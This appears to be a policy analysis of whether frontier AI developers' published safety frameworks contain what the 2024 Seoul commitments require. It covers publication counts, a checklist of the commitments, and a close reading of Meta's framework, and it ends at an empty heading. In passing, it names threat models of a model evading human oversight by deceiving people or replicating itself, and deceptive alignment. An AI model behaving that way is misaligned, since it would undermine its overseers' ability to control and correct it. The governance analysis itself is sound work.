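# Whether published frontier AI safety frameworks contain what the Seoul commitments require

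## What the Seoul commitments ask a safety framework to contain

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI, which the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies initially agreed to them. Each promised to develop its most capable models responsibly, in line with eight numbered paragraphs, and to publish a safety framework showing how. The commitments have no legal force and do not assign anyone to judge whether a company has kept them. Outsiders therefore have to check for themselves, and their findings depend a good deal on how they interpret the eight paragraphs.

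The UK government's press release of the same day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists sixteen initial signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, counts four more since then. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI among the twenty. The deadline for publishing was the next summit in the series, the AI Action Summit in Paris, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates to 10 and 11 February 2025.

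*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full wording of the commitments. It is a plain-text copy that AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, made in September 2024. The wording should still be current, because the update log on the UK government's page for the commitments shows only one change after the first publication, the addition of further organisations on 7 February 2025.

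### What a safety framework is

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and by the end of May 2024 three of the sixteen companies already had one: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents have similar contents despite their different names. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines safety frameworks as risk management policies that aim to keep the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI at an acceptable level. In a typical framework, the company identifies how its systems could lead to a catastrophe, describes how it will test for the capabilities involved, sets the safeguards for each level of capability, and explains how it will hold itself to these commitments. Much of the framework consists of what the *International AI Safety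 Report 2026* calls if-then commitments: if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, the company applies certain safeguards.

The Seoul text specifies a framework "focused on severe risks", which rules out some documents that look similar. METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices and that Samsung has published a safety framework for on-device AI. METR counts neither among the published frontier frameworks.

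The Seoul commitments do not specify how bad a risk must be to count as severe. Alaga and colleagues set their own threshold for catastrophic risk at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and concede that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. A day after the pledge, 27 countries and the European Union, but not the companies, signed a separate statement that gives some official guidance. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* lists the statement's two examples: a model that helps non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating itself.

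The definition of frontier AI leaves a second gap. The commitments apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A signatory whose best model is less capable than the leading ones could argue that it has no frontier model, so it has nothing to set thresholds for. That argument looks weaker against the duty to publish, because the signatories are named as having accepted it.

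### The checklist

The table turns the eight paragraphs into items that a reader can look for in a framework. Items 1 to 5 are the main content elements. Paragraphs I, V and VII come last because they mostly concern what a company does over time.

| No. | Paragraph | What the signatory promises | Strength of the wording | Can a text alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks, unless mitigated, become intolerable | "will" | Yes |
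| 1b | II | Make breaches assessable, and assess them | "should" for assessable, "will" for assessing | Only the first half |
| 1c | II | Take input from trusted actors | "should"; for home governments also "as appropriate" | No, a text can only report it |
| 1d | II | Align thresholds with relevant international agreements | "should" | Largely |
| 1e | II | Explain how it chose the thresholds | "should" | Yes |
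| 1f | II | Give specific examples of intolerable situations | "should" | Yes |
| 2 | III | Articulate how it will identify and implement mitigations | "will" | Yes |
| 3a | IV | Set out explicit processes for a crossed threshold | "will" | Yes |
| 3b | IV | Continue only if it judges that residual risk stays below the threshold | "will" | The rule yes, its use no |
| 3c | IV | Neither develop nor deploy if mitigations cannot suffice | "commit", "in the extreme" | The promise yes, its keeping no |
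| 4 | VI | Adhere to I–V, with governance, roles and sufficient resources | "will" | Only in part |
| 5 | VIII | Explain how outsiders are involved | "will", "if at all" | Yes |
| – | I | Assess risks across the life of a model | "will"; before and during training "as appropriate" | No |
| – | V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this | "will" | No |
| – | VII | Be publicly transparent about implementation | "will", with an exception | No |

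In the preamble, the signatories also affirm current best practices such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and giving users ways to recognise AI-generated images and sound. These practices are outside the numbered paragraphs, so a framework that omits them is not marked down on the checklist.

### Thresholds, part by part

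Paragraph II is the densest, and a framework can easily satisfy one half of it and miss the other. A note to the commitments lets companies define thresholds by "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts" or other factors, so a capability threshold satisfies item 1a. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a threshold gives no figure for the harm or the probability of harm that the company will accept. The commitments do not require companies to translate between capability thresholds and thresholds that give such figures. Several participants in discussions around the Paris summit pointed out that this is hard, according to the summary in *Risk thresholds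 for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site.

Some levels in a framework are not thresholds in the sense of paragraph II. Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk. It can release low and medium models under its ordinary responsible AI programme, while high and critical ones need further review and mitigations. Only the step from medium to high marks a risk that the company would not accept without mitigation. Someone checking for item 1a therefore has to look at what happens when a model reaches each level, since a level that only triggers more tests would not qualify.

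According to the note, for item 1b it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". If a company sets its threshold at "serious potential for misuse", no evaluator could tell when a model reaches it. The paragraph also requires companies to monitor how close a model is to a breach, which takes repeated testing and can't be verified from a policy document.

Item 1c barely defines the trusted actors. The one example it gives is home governments (those of the countries where the companies are headquartered), and it includes them only "as appropriate". Item 1d refers to agreements that the home government has joined, without naming any. The obvious candidates are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, both of which the 27 countries cited in their own statement a day later. A company seems unlikely to publish a threshold that openly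 conflicts with either, so this item probably does less than any other to distinguish good frameworks from bad ones.

Items 1e and 1f are more useful for assessing a company's thresholds. If the company explains how it arrived at a threshold (1e), readers can see whether it is based on a threat model or is only a round number. If the company gives specific examples of intolerable situations (1f), readers can test the abstract wording against them.

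### How firmly the wording binds

Each group of paragraphs opens with "They will", but some of the items underneath use softer terms. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) grades the commitments in company frameworks on a scale from "must" down to "may", building on the distinction legal drafters make between mandatory and permissive language. The same scale is useful for the pledge itself. Setting thresholds, articulating mitigations and laying out processes rank high on it. Four of the six parts of paragraph II use the weaker "should", as do the contents of the risk assessments in paragraph I. A framework that gives no example of an intolerable situation therefore omits something its company said it should include, which is a lesser failing than setting no thresholds. A count that weights every item equally hides this difference.

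Another of Zhu's rules helps with paragraph III. A list that begins with "including" sets the scope of a promise, so omitting a named item matters, whereas a list that begins with "for example" only illustrates. Under paragraph III, companies will describe mitigations "including safety and security-related" ones, "such as" changes to a model's behaviour and security controls for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). By Zhu's rule, a framework needs both safety and security measures, but not necessarily these two. Zhu devised the rule for corporate policies, and a diplomatic text drafted for sixteen companies to sign may not support such close reading, but the result seems sensible here.

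The halt commitment in item 3c is the firmest promise in the document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes it as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. It covers both development and deployment, but a framework may include only one of these, and METR checks for them separately. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described the companies as committing to thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", which is narrower than what they signed because it leaves out development. Under item 3b, however, the company itself assesses whether residual risk would stay below the threshold, so a company that always judges its mitigations adequate would never have to halt.

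Paragraph VIII is the weakest of the commitments because it requires only disclosure. Signatories will explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public are involved in assessing the risks of the models, judging whether the framework is adequate, and checking whether the company adheres to it. A company that states that no outsider is involved in any of these has met paragraph VIII in full, while one that has hired outside evaluators for years but leaves them out of its published documents has not. The first company would still fall short on item 1c, because signatories should obtain outside input on thresholds. The checklist therefore needs one entry for whether the framework discloses external involvement and another for whether the company obtains it.

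### Presence, quality and conduct

These cases require separating three questions about a framework: whether its text contains the element (conformity), whether the element is any good (quality), and whether the company acts on it (conduct). Conformity is the narrowest. Suppose a company declares that it would find a model intolerable if the model could, on its own, kill half of humanity. The company conforms on item 1a because it has set a threshold. But the threshold is nearly worthless as a guard against severe risk, because so much harm falls below it. Reading the framework also can't establish whether the company runs the tests that would reveal a breach.

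Alaga and colleagues make a related division in their grading scheme. They grade whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether third parties can verify either. None of their criteria is simply the presence of the Seoul elements, so a framework could contain every element and still earn the lowest grade.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly determine whether a company had kept them. A lenient check of a framework's contents may count such commitments as present, but they are too indefinite to check the company's conduct against. Checking conduct also requires a different kind of evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute says that effectively implementing a framework means demonstrating that a given system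 is safe, and it recommends that developers do so with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence about that system.

Readers can check only part of paragraph VI from a framework's text. A framework can name the committee that approves a release and the executive who answers for it, but whether those people have "sufficient resources" depends on budgets and staff. Paragraph V is similar, since a company's written promise to keep investing in risk assessment is no evidence that it does.

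A company must also act to meet paragraph I, and paragraph VII is supposed to let outsiders see what it does. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) examines the overlap between these paragraphs and lists what a company might disclose about a large training run: the computing cluster's location and owner, the security steps the company has taken, the internal teams and outside bodies that will run evaluations, and how many weeks they will have. Almost none of this belongs in a standing policy, because it changes with each model.

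Paragraph VII also has an exception, which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described at the time as a limit on the promise of transparency. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home government. A framework may therefore have a legitimate reason to say little about security controls, and a reader without access to the private version cannot tell whether it does. The exception applies to transparency about implementation, not to the duties to set out thresholds and processes, so a company could hardly cite secrecy as a reason for not publishing thresholds.

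### Where an element has to stand

On a strict reading of the commitments, every element must appear in the framework itself. A more lenient reading would also include other public documents, such as governance pages, policies written for regulators, or system cards (the reports that companies publish along with a new model). If a company's framework has thresholds and mitigations but doesn't say who is responsible, and its website has a detailed page on AI governance, the company fails item 4 on the strict reading but could meet it on the lenient one.

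Official statements support the strict reading for some elements. The UK government's press release said that "the frameworks will also outline" when severe risks become intolerable and what companies will do to stay within the thresholds. The same expectation appears in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, an invitation to a preparatory meeting before the Paris summit. Alaga and colleagues also read the commitments as listing elements that frameworks should include. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the commitments most strictly. Its February 2025 press release, reprinted in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), said that most signatories had failed to live up to "every component of the promise as described".

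The lenient reading rests on the wording of the pledge. The signatories undertake to act in accordance with the eight paragraphs and to demonstrate this by publishing a framework. The paragraphs use verbs like "set out", "articulate" and "explain", but never specify which document should do this. The press release also treats the halt commitment a little differently from the thresholds, describing it as something "the companies have also committed to" without mentioning the frameworks. Still, it is not very convincing to argue that a signatory made the halt commitment by signing in Seoul and need not repeat it in a framework, because paragraph IV requires explicit processes for crossed thresholds and includes the promise to halt among them.

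Paragraph VIII refers to the adequacy of "their safety framework (as described under I-VI)", which suggests that the drafters saw paragraphs I to VI as a description of the framework. So the strict reading is the better one for items 1 to 4. Paragraph VIII adds the explanation of outside involvement separately, and that could be published anywhere. However, the phrase is only a parenthesis, and paragraph VI uses "frameworks" in another sense, for internal governance arrangements, so a company with a well-documented governance page could reasonably dispute the strict reading.

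The choice matters in practice because companies do move commitments between documents. Zhu tracks commitments that companies remove from a framework and keep only in a companion document, and found that Anthropic had moved its security-audit commitments into a separate compliance document. A strict reader would count this as a gap in the framework, while a lenient reader would accept the commitments in their new location. Even on the lenient reading, a companion document cannot replace the framework itself, which the pledge requires by name. A system card also generally records how a company treated one model at one time, so unless it contains a standing rule, it does not establish what the company will do with the next model.

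### Changing a framework later

The preamble also allows the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to three outcomes to evolve, because the science is still developing. These outcomes, which are the headings over the numbered paragraphs, are effective management of risk, accountability, and appropriate transparency towards outsiders. The companies commit to being transparent about any changes in approach, "including their reasons, through public updates".

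How much this permits is unclear. On a narrow interpretation, a company may revise how it carries out each paragraph, for example by replacing one capability threshold with a better one, but must keep every element. The parenthesis supports a broader interpretation, in which the contents of the eight paragraphs are the approaches that may evolve and only the outcomes stay fixed. A company could then drop its halt commitment, publish its reasons, and claim that it still complies with the pledge. This would make nearly every content element optional for any company willing to write an explanation. The wording allows the broader interpretation, although it is hard to reconcile with the firm "will" of paragraph IV and the drafters are very unlikely to have wanted it.

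The clause is also vague about what a public update must contain. Zhu distinguishes a justification, which explains why a framework changed, from an enumeration, which lists each change. The clause requires transparency about the change, including the reasons for it, so a justification alone seems insufficient, but it does not require a full list. According to Zhu, when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, it explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments and described the changes by class without itemising them. That probably satisfies the clause, though a reader would still have to compare the two versions to find out whether a particular checklist item had survived.

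## Counts of which signatories published a framework

The simplest check is whether a signatory has published a framework at all. METR's index of frontier safety policies lists the signatories that have and those that have not. In mid-March 2025, about a month after the Paris deadline, it listed eleven companies with a framework and seven without. By December 2025, the counts were twelve and six. IBM and Samsung, which METR puts in a separate note, bring the total to twenty on both dates.

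NVIDIA accounts for the whole change. METR already counted it among twelve publishers in the second edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also from March 2025. The total therefore rose by one within a few weeks and then stayed the same for the rest of the year.

| Company | Framework | First publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
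| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023, as a beta |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 as a draft, 20 August 2025 in final form |
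| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By mid-March 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By mid-March 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By mid-March 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Probably March 2025 |

Some of the dates are more reliable than others. Those for the first five companies come from a March 2026 copy of METR's index in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The dates for Amazon, Cohere and xAI's draft come from the names of files METR linked to, and a file name may reflect a later upload. The date of xAI's final text comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

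The six signatories without a framework in December 2025 were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of these, only Inflection AI is American. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere (Cohere, Naver and G42). None of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

Other writers also give the figure of twelve, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Stelling and colleagues cite earlier work for the figure and refer readers to METR for the list. If METR's index contained an error, such as omitting a framework posted only in Chinese, other writers could easily repeat it.

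### The six non-publishers in 2026

There is good later evidence on two of the six. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers nine developers, seven of them signatories. It agrees with METR on all seven. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have not. Nearly sixteen months after the deadline, the index still recommended that both publish one.

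Both companies are still in the AI business. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model. It notes that Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, with a market value of $7 billion.

Z.ai does seem to have some of the practices that a framework would describe. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the index credits it with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents and some mitigation of threats from models used inside the company. The index also gives graders a guide to Chinese regulation so that they do not judge Chinese companies by American and European assumptions, which put more weight on voluntary self-governance and public documentation. This difference may explain why all three Chinese signatories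 lack a framework, but it is a weak excuse because they agreed to public documentation.

Mistral has not published a framework, but it has signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Mistral may therefore have given regulators a framework privately, or may do so later, but that would not meet the Seoul commitment to publish one. Meta declined to sign the Code but has had a public framework since February 2025.

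For the other four companies, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, the latest firm evidence is still METR's list of December 2025, and there is no sign of a framework from any of them. AIAL's *Minimax M3* (2026), an assessment of MiniMax's transparency about training, records that the company released its M3 model on 1 June 2026 and updated the model's public summary on 22 July. The summary describes how MiniMax trained the model and does not substitute for a policy on severe risks. Even if all four companies had published a framework since December, the total would be sixteen of twenty, or 80%.

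### Borderline documents

METR leaves IBM and Samsung out of its count, but notes in a footnote to its March 2025 report that both companies published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. Whether to include them depends on how much weight one gives to the requirement that a framework be "focused on severe risks".

IBM's summary of its existing governance practices fairly clearly fails that requirement. A company can have thorough procedures for bias, privacy and product quality without having considered what it would do if a model could help someone make a pathogen.

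Samsung's document has the right title but covers AI that runs on the user's own device. Models small enough to run on a phone are unlikely to match the world's most advanced models, so the framework probably covers no model to which the commitments apply. It isn't the document Samsung promised, although Samsung could reasonably reply that it makes no frontier models and has published a policy for the models it does make.

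Excluding IBM for lacking a focus on severe risks makes it harder to justify counting Cohere, as METR does. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR notes that it focuses on risks to Cohere's business customers. Some of these harms are grave, but few resemble the chemical and biological weapons or loss of human control that governments had in mind at Seoul. METR would presumably answer that Cohere at least wrote a policy for its models in response to named threats, whereas IBM described its existing practices. That distinction seems defensible, though a stricter reader would exclude Cohere and count eleven publishers.

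xAI counts as having published a framework, but on a strict reading it missed the deadline, which was the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's link to xAI's draft has 20 February 2025 in the file name, nine days after the summit ended, although xAI may have posted an earlier copy. The draft described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk, so it showed what xAI was considering without adopting a policy. xAI published the final version on 20 August, six months after the deadline.

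However, a provisional label doesn't settle whether a document counts as a published framework. In mid-March 2025 OpenAI's framework was still the beta of December 2023, which OpenAI replaced with version 2 on 15 April. But the beta was already a policy in force, unlike xAI's proposal. For example, it allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation.

A count of published frameworks doesn't show whether companies have fully implemented them, even when the texts are final. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's status, at least, is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

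### Publication by the deadline

The signatories promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, so a count from December 2025 includes companies that missed the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had certainly published by the summit, and Amazon very probably had too. Cohere published sometime in February, and G42, Magic and Naver published by mid-March, so these four may also have met the deadline. At most ten of the twenty signatories (50%) met it, or eleven (55%) if xAI's draft counts. The true figure is probably close to the maximum, because many companies published in the days before the summit.

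NVIDIA appears to be the only one of the twelve companies with nothing public at the deadline. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported on 7 February that NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the commitments. They had only three days before the summit opened, so it would be harsh to call NVIDIA's framework late in the same sense as that of xAI, which signed in May 2024 and had almost nine months. The original sixteen signatories are the better group for judging punctuality.

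Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework before the Seoul summit, so three of the twelve frameworks did not result from the pledge. These companies still kept the promise, because a signatory that already has a framework need not write a second one. Of the seventeen signatories that had no framework at the time of the pledge, nine (53%) later published one. Among the original sixteen signatories, thirteen had no framework at that time, and seven of those (54%) later published one.

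Most of those nine frameworks appeared in 2025. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that "at least 12" companies had frameworks in November 2025, and that the number had more than doubled during the year. If the total was exactly twelve, at most five existed at the end of 2024. Three frameworks predate Seoul, so at most two new ones were published between May and December 2024.

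Most companies that responded to the pledge did so just before the deadline. Meta published a week before the summit, Microsoft two days before, and Amazon apparently a day before. Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its framework in the same month. This clustering is the best evidence that the pledge changed what companies did, because a gradual spread of good practice would not have produced it. The pledge may not have been the only cause, since some of these companies may already have been planning a framework and used the summit as a convenient occasion to announce it.

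### How the counting rule changes the rate

| Counting rule | Published | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's list, all signatories | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| The same, with IBM and Samsung | 14 | 20 | 70% |
| METR's list, original signatories only | 10 | 16 | 63% |
| The same, with IBM and Samsung | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Published by mid-March 2025, with xAI's draft | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| Published by mid-March 2025, without xAI's draft | 10 | 20 | 50% |
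| New frameworks from signatories that had none before the pledge | 9 | 17 | 53% |

The share of signatories that published a framework ranges from half to three quarters, depending on which documents and signatories are counted. Including the borderline documents from IBM and Samsung raises the share by at least ten percentage points, while restricting the count to the original sixteen signatories raises it by only three to five. The four later signatories make little difference because two of them, NVIDIA and Magic, published frameworks and the other two, MiniMax and 01.AI, did not.

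Twelve of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul, or 75%, published a framework if IBM's and Samsung's documents are accepted. The table also gives METR's count of twelve publishers, but that count includes NVIDIA and Magic, which were not among the original sixteen. Dividing METR's count by sixteen therefore doesn't give the share of original signatories that published, even though the result is also 75%.

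Sixty percent is the most defensible figure for how many signatories have published the kind of framework they promised. It is a share of all the companies that signed, and it includes late frameworks but excludes the two documents that are not about severe risks from frontier models. About half is a fairer figure for how many kept the promise on time.

The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between publication and content. Studies of content usually calculate percentages from the twelve signatories that published a framework, leaving out the eight that did not. If nine of the twelve frameworks contain some element, the rate is 75% among publishers but 45% among all twenty signatories. Comparing the 75% with the 60% publication rate would make it seem that more signatories included the element than published a framework, which is impossible.

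## Direct checks of frameworks against the pledge's wording

A company can publish a framework that leaves out much of what the pledge's eight paragraphs ask for. The Midas Project checked for such gaps in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which gives each of the sixteen original signatories a letter grade. It opened the tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the commitments were due, and announced the results on 19 February in a press release that the Journal of Cyber Policy reprinted.

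According to the release, ten of the sixteen companies "failed to publicly fulfill every component" of the pledge. This must mean that each missed at least one component, not all of them, because Meta is among the ten and its framework contains thresholds. On that reading, the other six had everything the tracker looked for. The release does not list those six, and besides Meta it names only xAI and Mistral AI as falling short. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

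### Full conformity compared with publication

By mid-March 2025, ten of the same sixteen companies (about 63%) had published a framework listed on METR's index, while 38% had fulfilled every component. The second figure could not have been higher than the first, so only the size of the gap is informative.

The other six, including IBM and Samsung, are not on METR's list. If The Midas Project classified companies as METR does, these six make up most of the ten that fell short, and only four companies published an incomplete framework. Meta would be one of the four, and xAI probably another.

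The count of four incomplete frameworks could be too high or too low. The Midas Project may have treated xAI as having published nothing, because xAI's draft may have appeared only after the press release. In that case, three of nine frameworks were incomplete. If The Midas Project accepted the documents from IBM and Samsung as frameworks, as many as six of twelve could have been incomplete. Between half and two thirds of the published frameworks therefore passed the tracker's test of content.

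The companies that published frameworks did better than the press release's headline suggests. By METR's classification, more companies failed in February 2025 because they had published nothing than because their text was incomplete. The six F grades may well have gone to the six companies without a framework, but the release doesn't list who received them.

### What the grades measure

Six companies fulfilled every component, yet none of the sixteen scored above a B-, so the grades must measure something besides conformity. The Midas Project intended them as an opinionated view of how good the commitments are as written and, where there is evidence, how well companies carry them out. Each grade thus combines conformity, quality and conduct. An F for a company with no framework reflects missing text, while Anthropic's B- probably reflects the strength of what it wrote. The count of six is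 therefore a better measure of conformity than the grades.

The Midas Project's count of six is closer to an upper limit on full conformity in February 2025 than to a neutral estimate. The Midas Project found that risk thresholds were "vague and non-comprehensive" across all the companies, and it named OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. The pledge never lists the risks that a framework must cover, so covering too few does not breach it. But vague thresholds conflict with item 1b of the checklist, and if every company's thresholds are vague, a strict grader could fail all sixteen on that item. The Midas Project must either have left that item out of its components or accepted fairly loose thresholds as assessable.

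Probably no one could grade "every component" in full, either. Paragraphs V and VI are too general to grade from a framework's text alone, and grading paragraph VI largely means grading the earlier paragraphs again. The pledge also does not specify where a threshold should lie or how strong a mitigation has to be. Those two choices determine most of a framework's value, but they would have been difficult to settle in advance for sixteen companies with very different models.

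Conditional promises are also hard to grade. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described some mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do little for society if competitors with equally capable models go without them. That argument has some merit, but the Seoul commitments contain no such condition. A grader has to decide whether a company that "may" follow its own process has set out a process it intends to follow, as paragraph IV requires.

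The Midas Project is an advocacy group that campaigns for companies to keep their safety promises, so it has some interest in finding that they haven't. In its release, however, it credits OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing the misuse of models for biological weapons and cyberattacks, as well as model autonomy and deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developer's aims). A more serious limit is that the grades come from a single organisation, and another reached a different verdict on at least one company.

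### Meta's first framework, item by item

That company is Meta, and the press release gives no specific reason for listing it among the ten. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy commended Meta for fulfilling its commitments, although it is also an advocacy group and had several criticisms of the framework. Checking the framework against the checklist shows how both groups could be right.

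Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025 and tied it explicitly to the Seoul commitments. The table below compares version 1.1 with the strict reading of the pledge.

| Item | Verdict | Meta's wording | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a Thresholds | Met | "Stop development"; "Do not release" | The critical and high levels each mark a risk that Meta would not accept without mitigation |
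| 1b Breach assessable | Partly met | "not sufficiently robust as to provide definitive quantitative metrics for uplift" | Senior staff decide case by case |
| 1c Trusted actors | Met | "engagements with governments, external experts, and the wider AI community" | Meta reports the input but gives no details |
| 1d International agreements | Not shown | None | The main text names no agreement |
| 1e Explanation of thresholds | Met | "we have adopted an outcomes-led approach" | Meta gives its reasoning and four criteria |
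| 1f Examples | Met | "Automate end-to-end scam flows" | Eight threat scenarios under six catastrophic outcomes |
| 2 Mitigations | Met | "Misuse filtering, response protocols" | Meta covers both safety and security, briefly |
| 3a Process for a crossed threshold | Met | "we will pause development while we investigate" | Four steps follow at the critical level |
| 3b Residual risk | Largely met | "Implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels" | Clear for release, less so for development |
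| 3c Halt commitment | Met | "we will stop development" | Applies when Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
| 4 Governance and roles | Partly met | "a leadership team" | No named post or body, and nothing on resources |
| 5 Outside involvement | Partly met | "including external subject matter experts where relevant" | Nothing on outsiders checking adherence |

Meta does best at explaining its thresholds. It starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with little skill, and works back to scenarios that could cause them. An outcome qualifies only if it has a plausible causal path, would be catastrophic, is "net new" (nobody could achieve it with existing tools), and is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

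The examples are also fairly specific. In one, a model finds and exploits software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, for much less than the black-market price. Meta is still working out how to balance transparency and security, so it withholds the detailed steps of each scenario, which seems reasonable for weapons.

#### The "uniquely enable" test

Meta's critical level is much weaker than it looks. A model reaches it only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta defines to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If another developer has already released a model that can guide a small group through a dangerous laboratory protocol, and Meta then trains one that does it equally well, Meta's model isn't critical because the scenario could occur without it.

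The high level may not catch this case either, even though its bar of "significant uplift" towards a scenario is lower. Meta measures uplift by comparing people who have the new model with a control group that has existing AI models. A new model that only matches the best available one would give little or no uplift, so it would count as moderate, and the instruction at that level is "Release". Taken literally, the definitions also leave a gap between the high and critical levels. A high-risk model must not enable any scenario and a critical one must enable it uniquely, so a model that enables a scenario which other models also enable fits neither description.

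Comparing a model with what already exists is reasonable, because withholding a capability that is freely available prevents little harm and would hold back useful models. The argument is much weaker when several companies reach a capability at about the same time, because each can cite the others' models to justify releasing its own. Meta's stated intention to keep releasing model weights openly also matters, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a competitor can withdraw a hosted model or tighten its safeguards.

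These problems don't prevent the framework from meeting item 1a, which requires only that thresholds exist, but they do affect the quality of the thresholds and item 1b. Meta defines "moderate" risk as the absence of significant uplift, and mitigations have to bring a riskier model down to that level. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends almost entirely on the meaning of "significant". Meta explains the word circularly, as significantly better performance on the tasks needed for a catastrophic outcome, and leaves the final judgement to senior decision-makers. An outsider with full access to the test results still couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

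A second, smaller weakness is that Meta's framework is inconsistent about which models it covers. Meta uses the Seoul definition in the introduction, which includes models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but the glossary includes only models that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, the framework would not cover a model exactly as capable as the leading one.

#### After a model crosses the critical threshold

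Under Meta's framework, if a model appears to uniquely enable a scenario, the company first tries to reduce the risk to moderate. It then looks for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe, such as a further stage of weapon production that the model cannot help with. If it finds any, it adds new scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again. If it finds none, it stops developing the model until it has adequate mitigations.

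The third step is unusual because it lets a company respond to a crossed threshold by rewriting the document that contains the threshold. Meta says explicitly that the model can move down to the high level in the new version. It argues that each scenario covers only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so completing one part doesn't prove that the whole path is open. That is probably true of many scenarios, but a company should identify the remaining barriers before the test, when it doesn't yet have a finished model it wants to keep. The process is explicit enough to meet item 3a, but a company could follow it faithfully without ever halting.

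Meta promises protections against hacking and theft without qualification at the high risk level. At the critical level, where theft would do the most damage, it promises them only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The feasibility condition is unavoidable, but "commercially practicable" lets the company weigh the cost of a safeguard against its business, which makes the promise very hard to break.

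#### Why the graders disagreed

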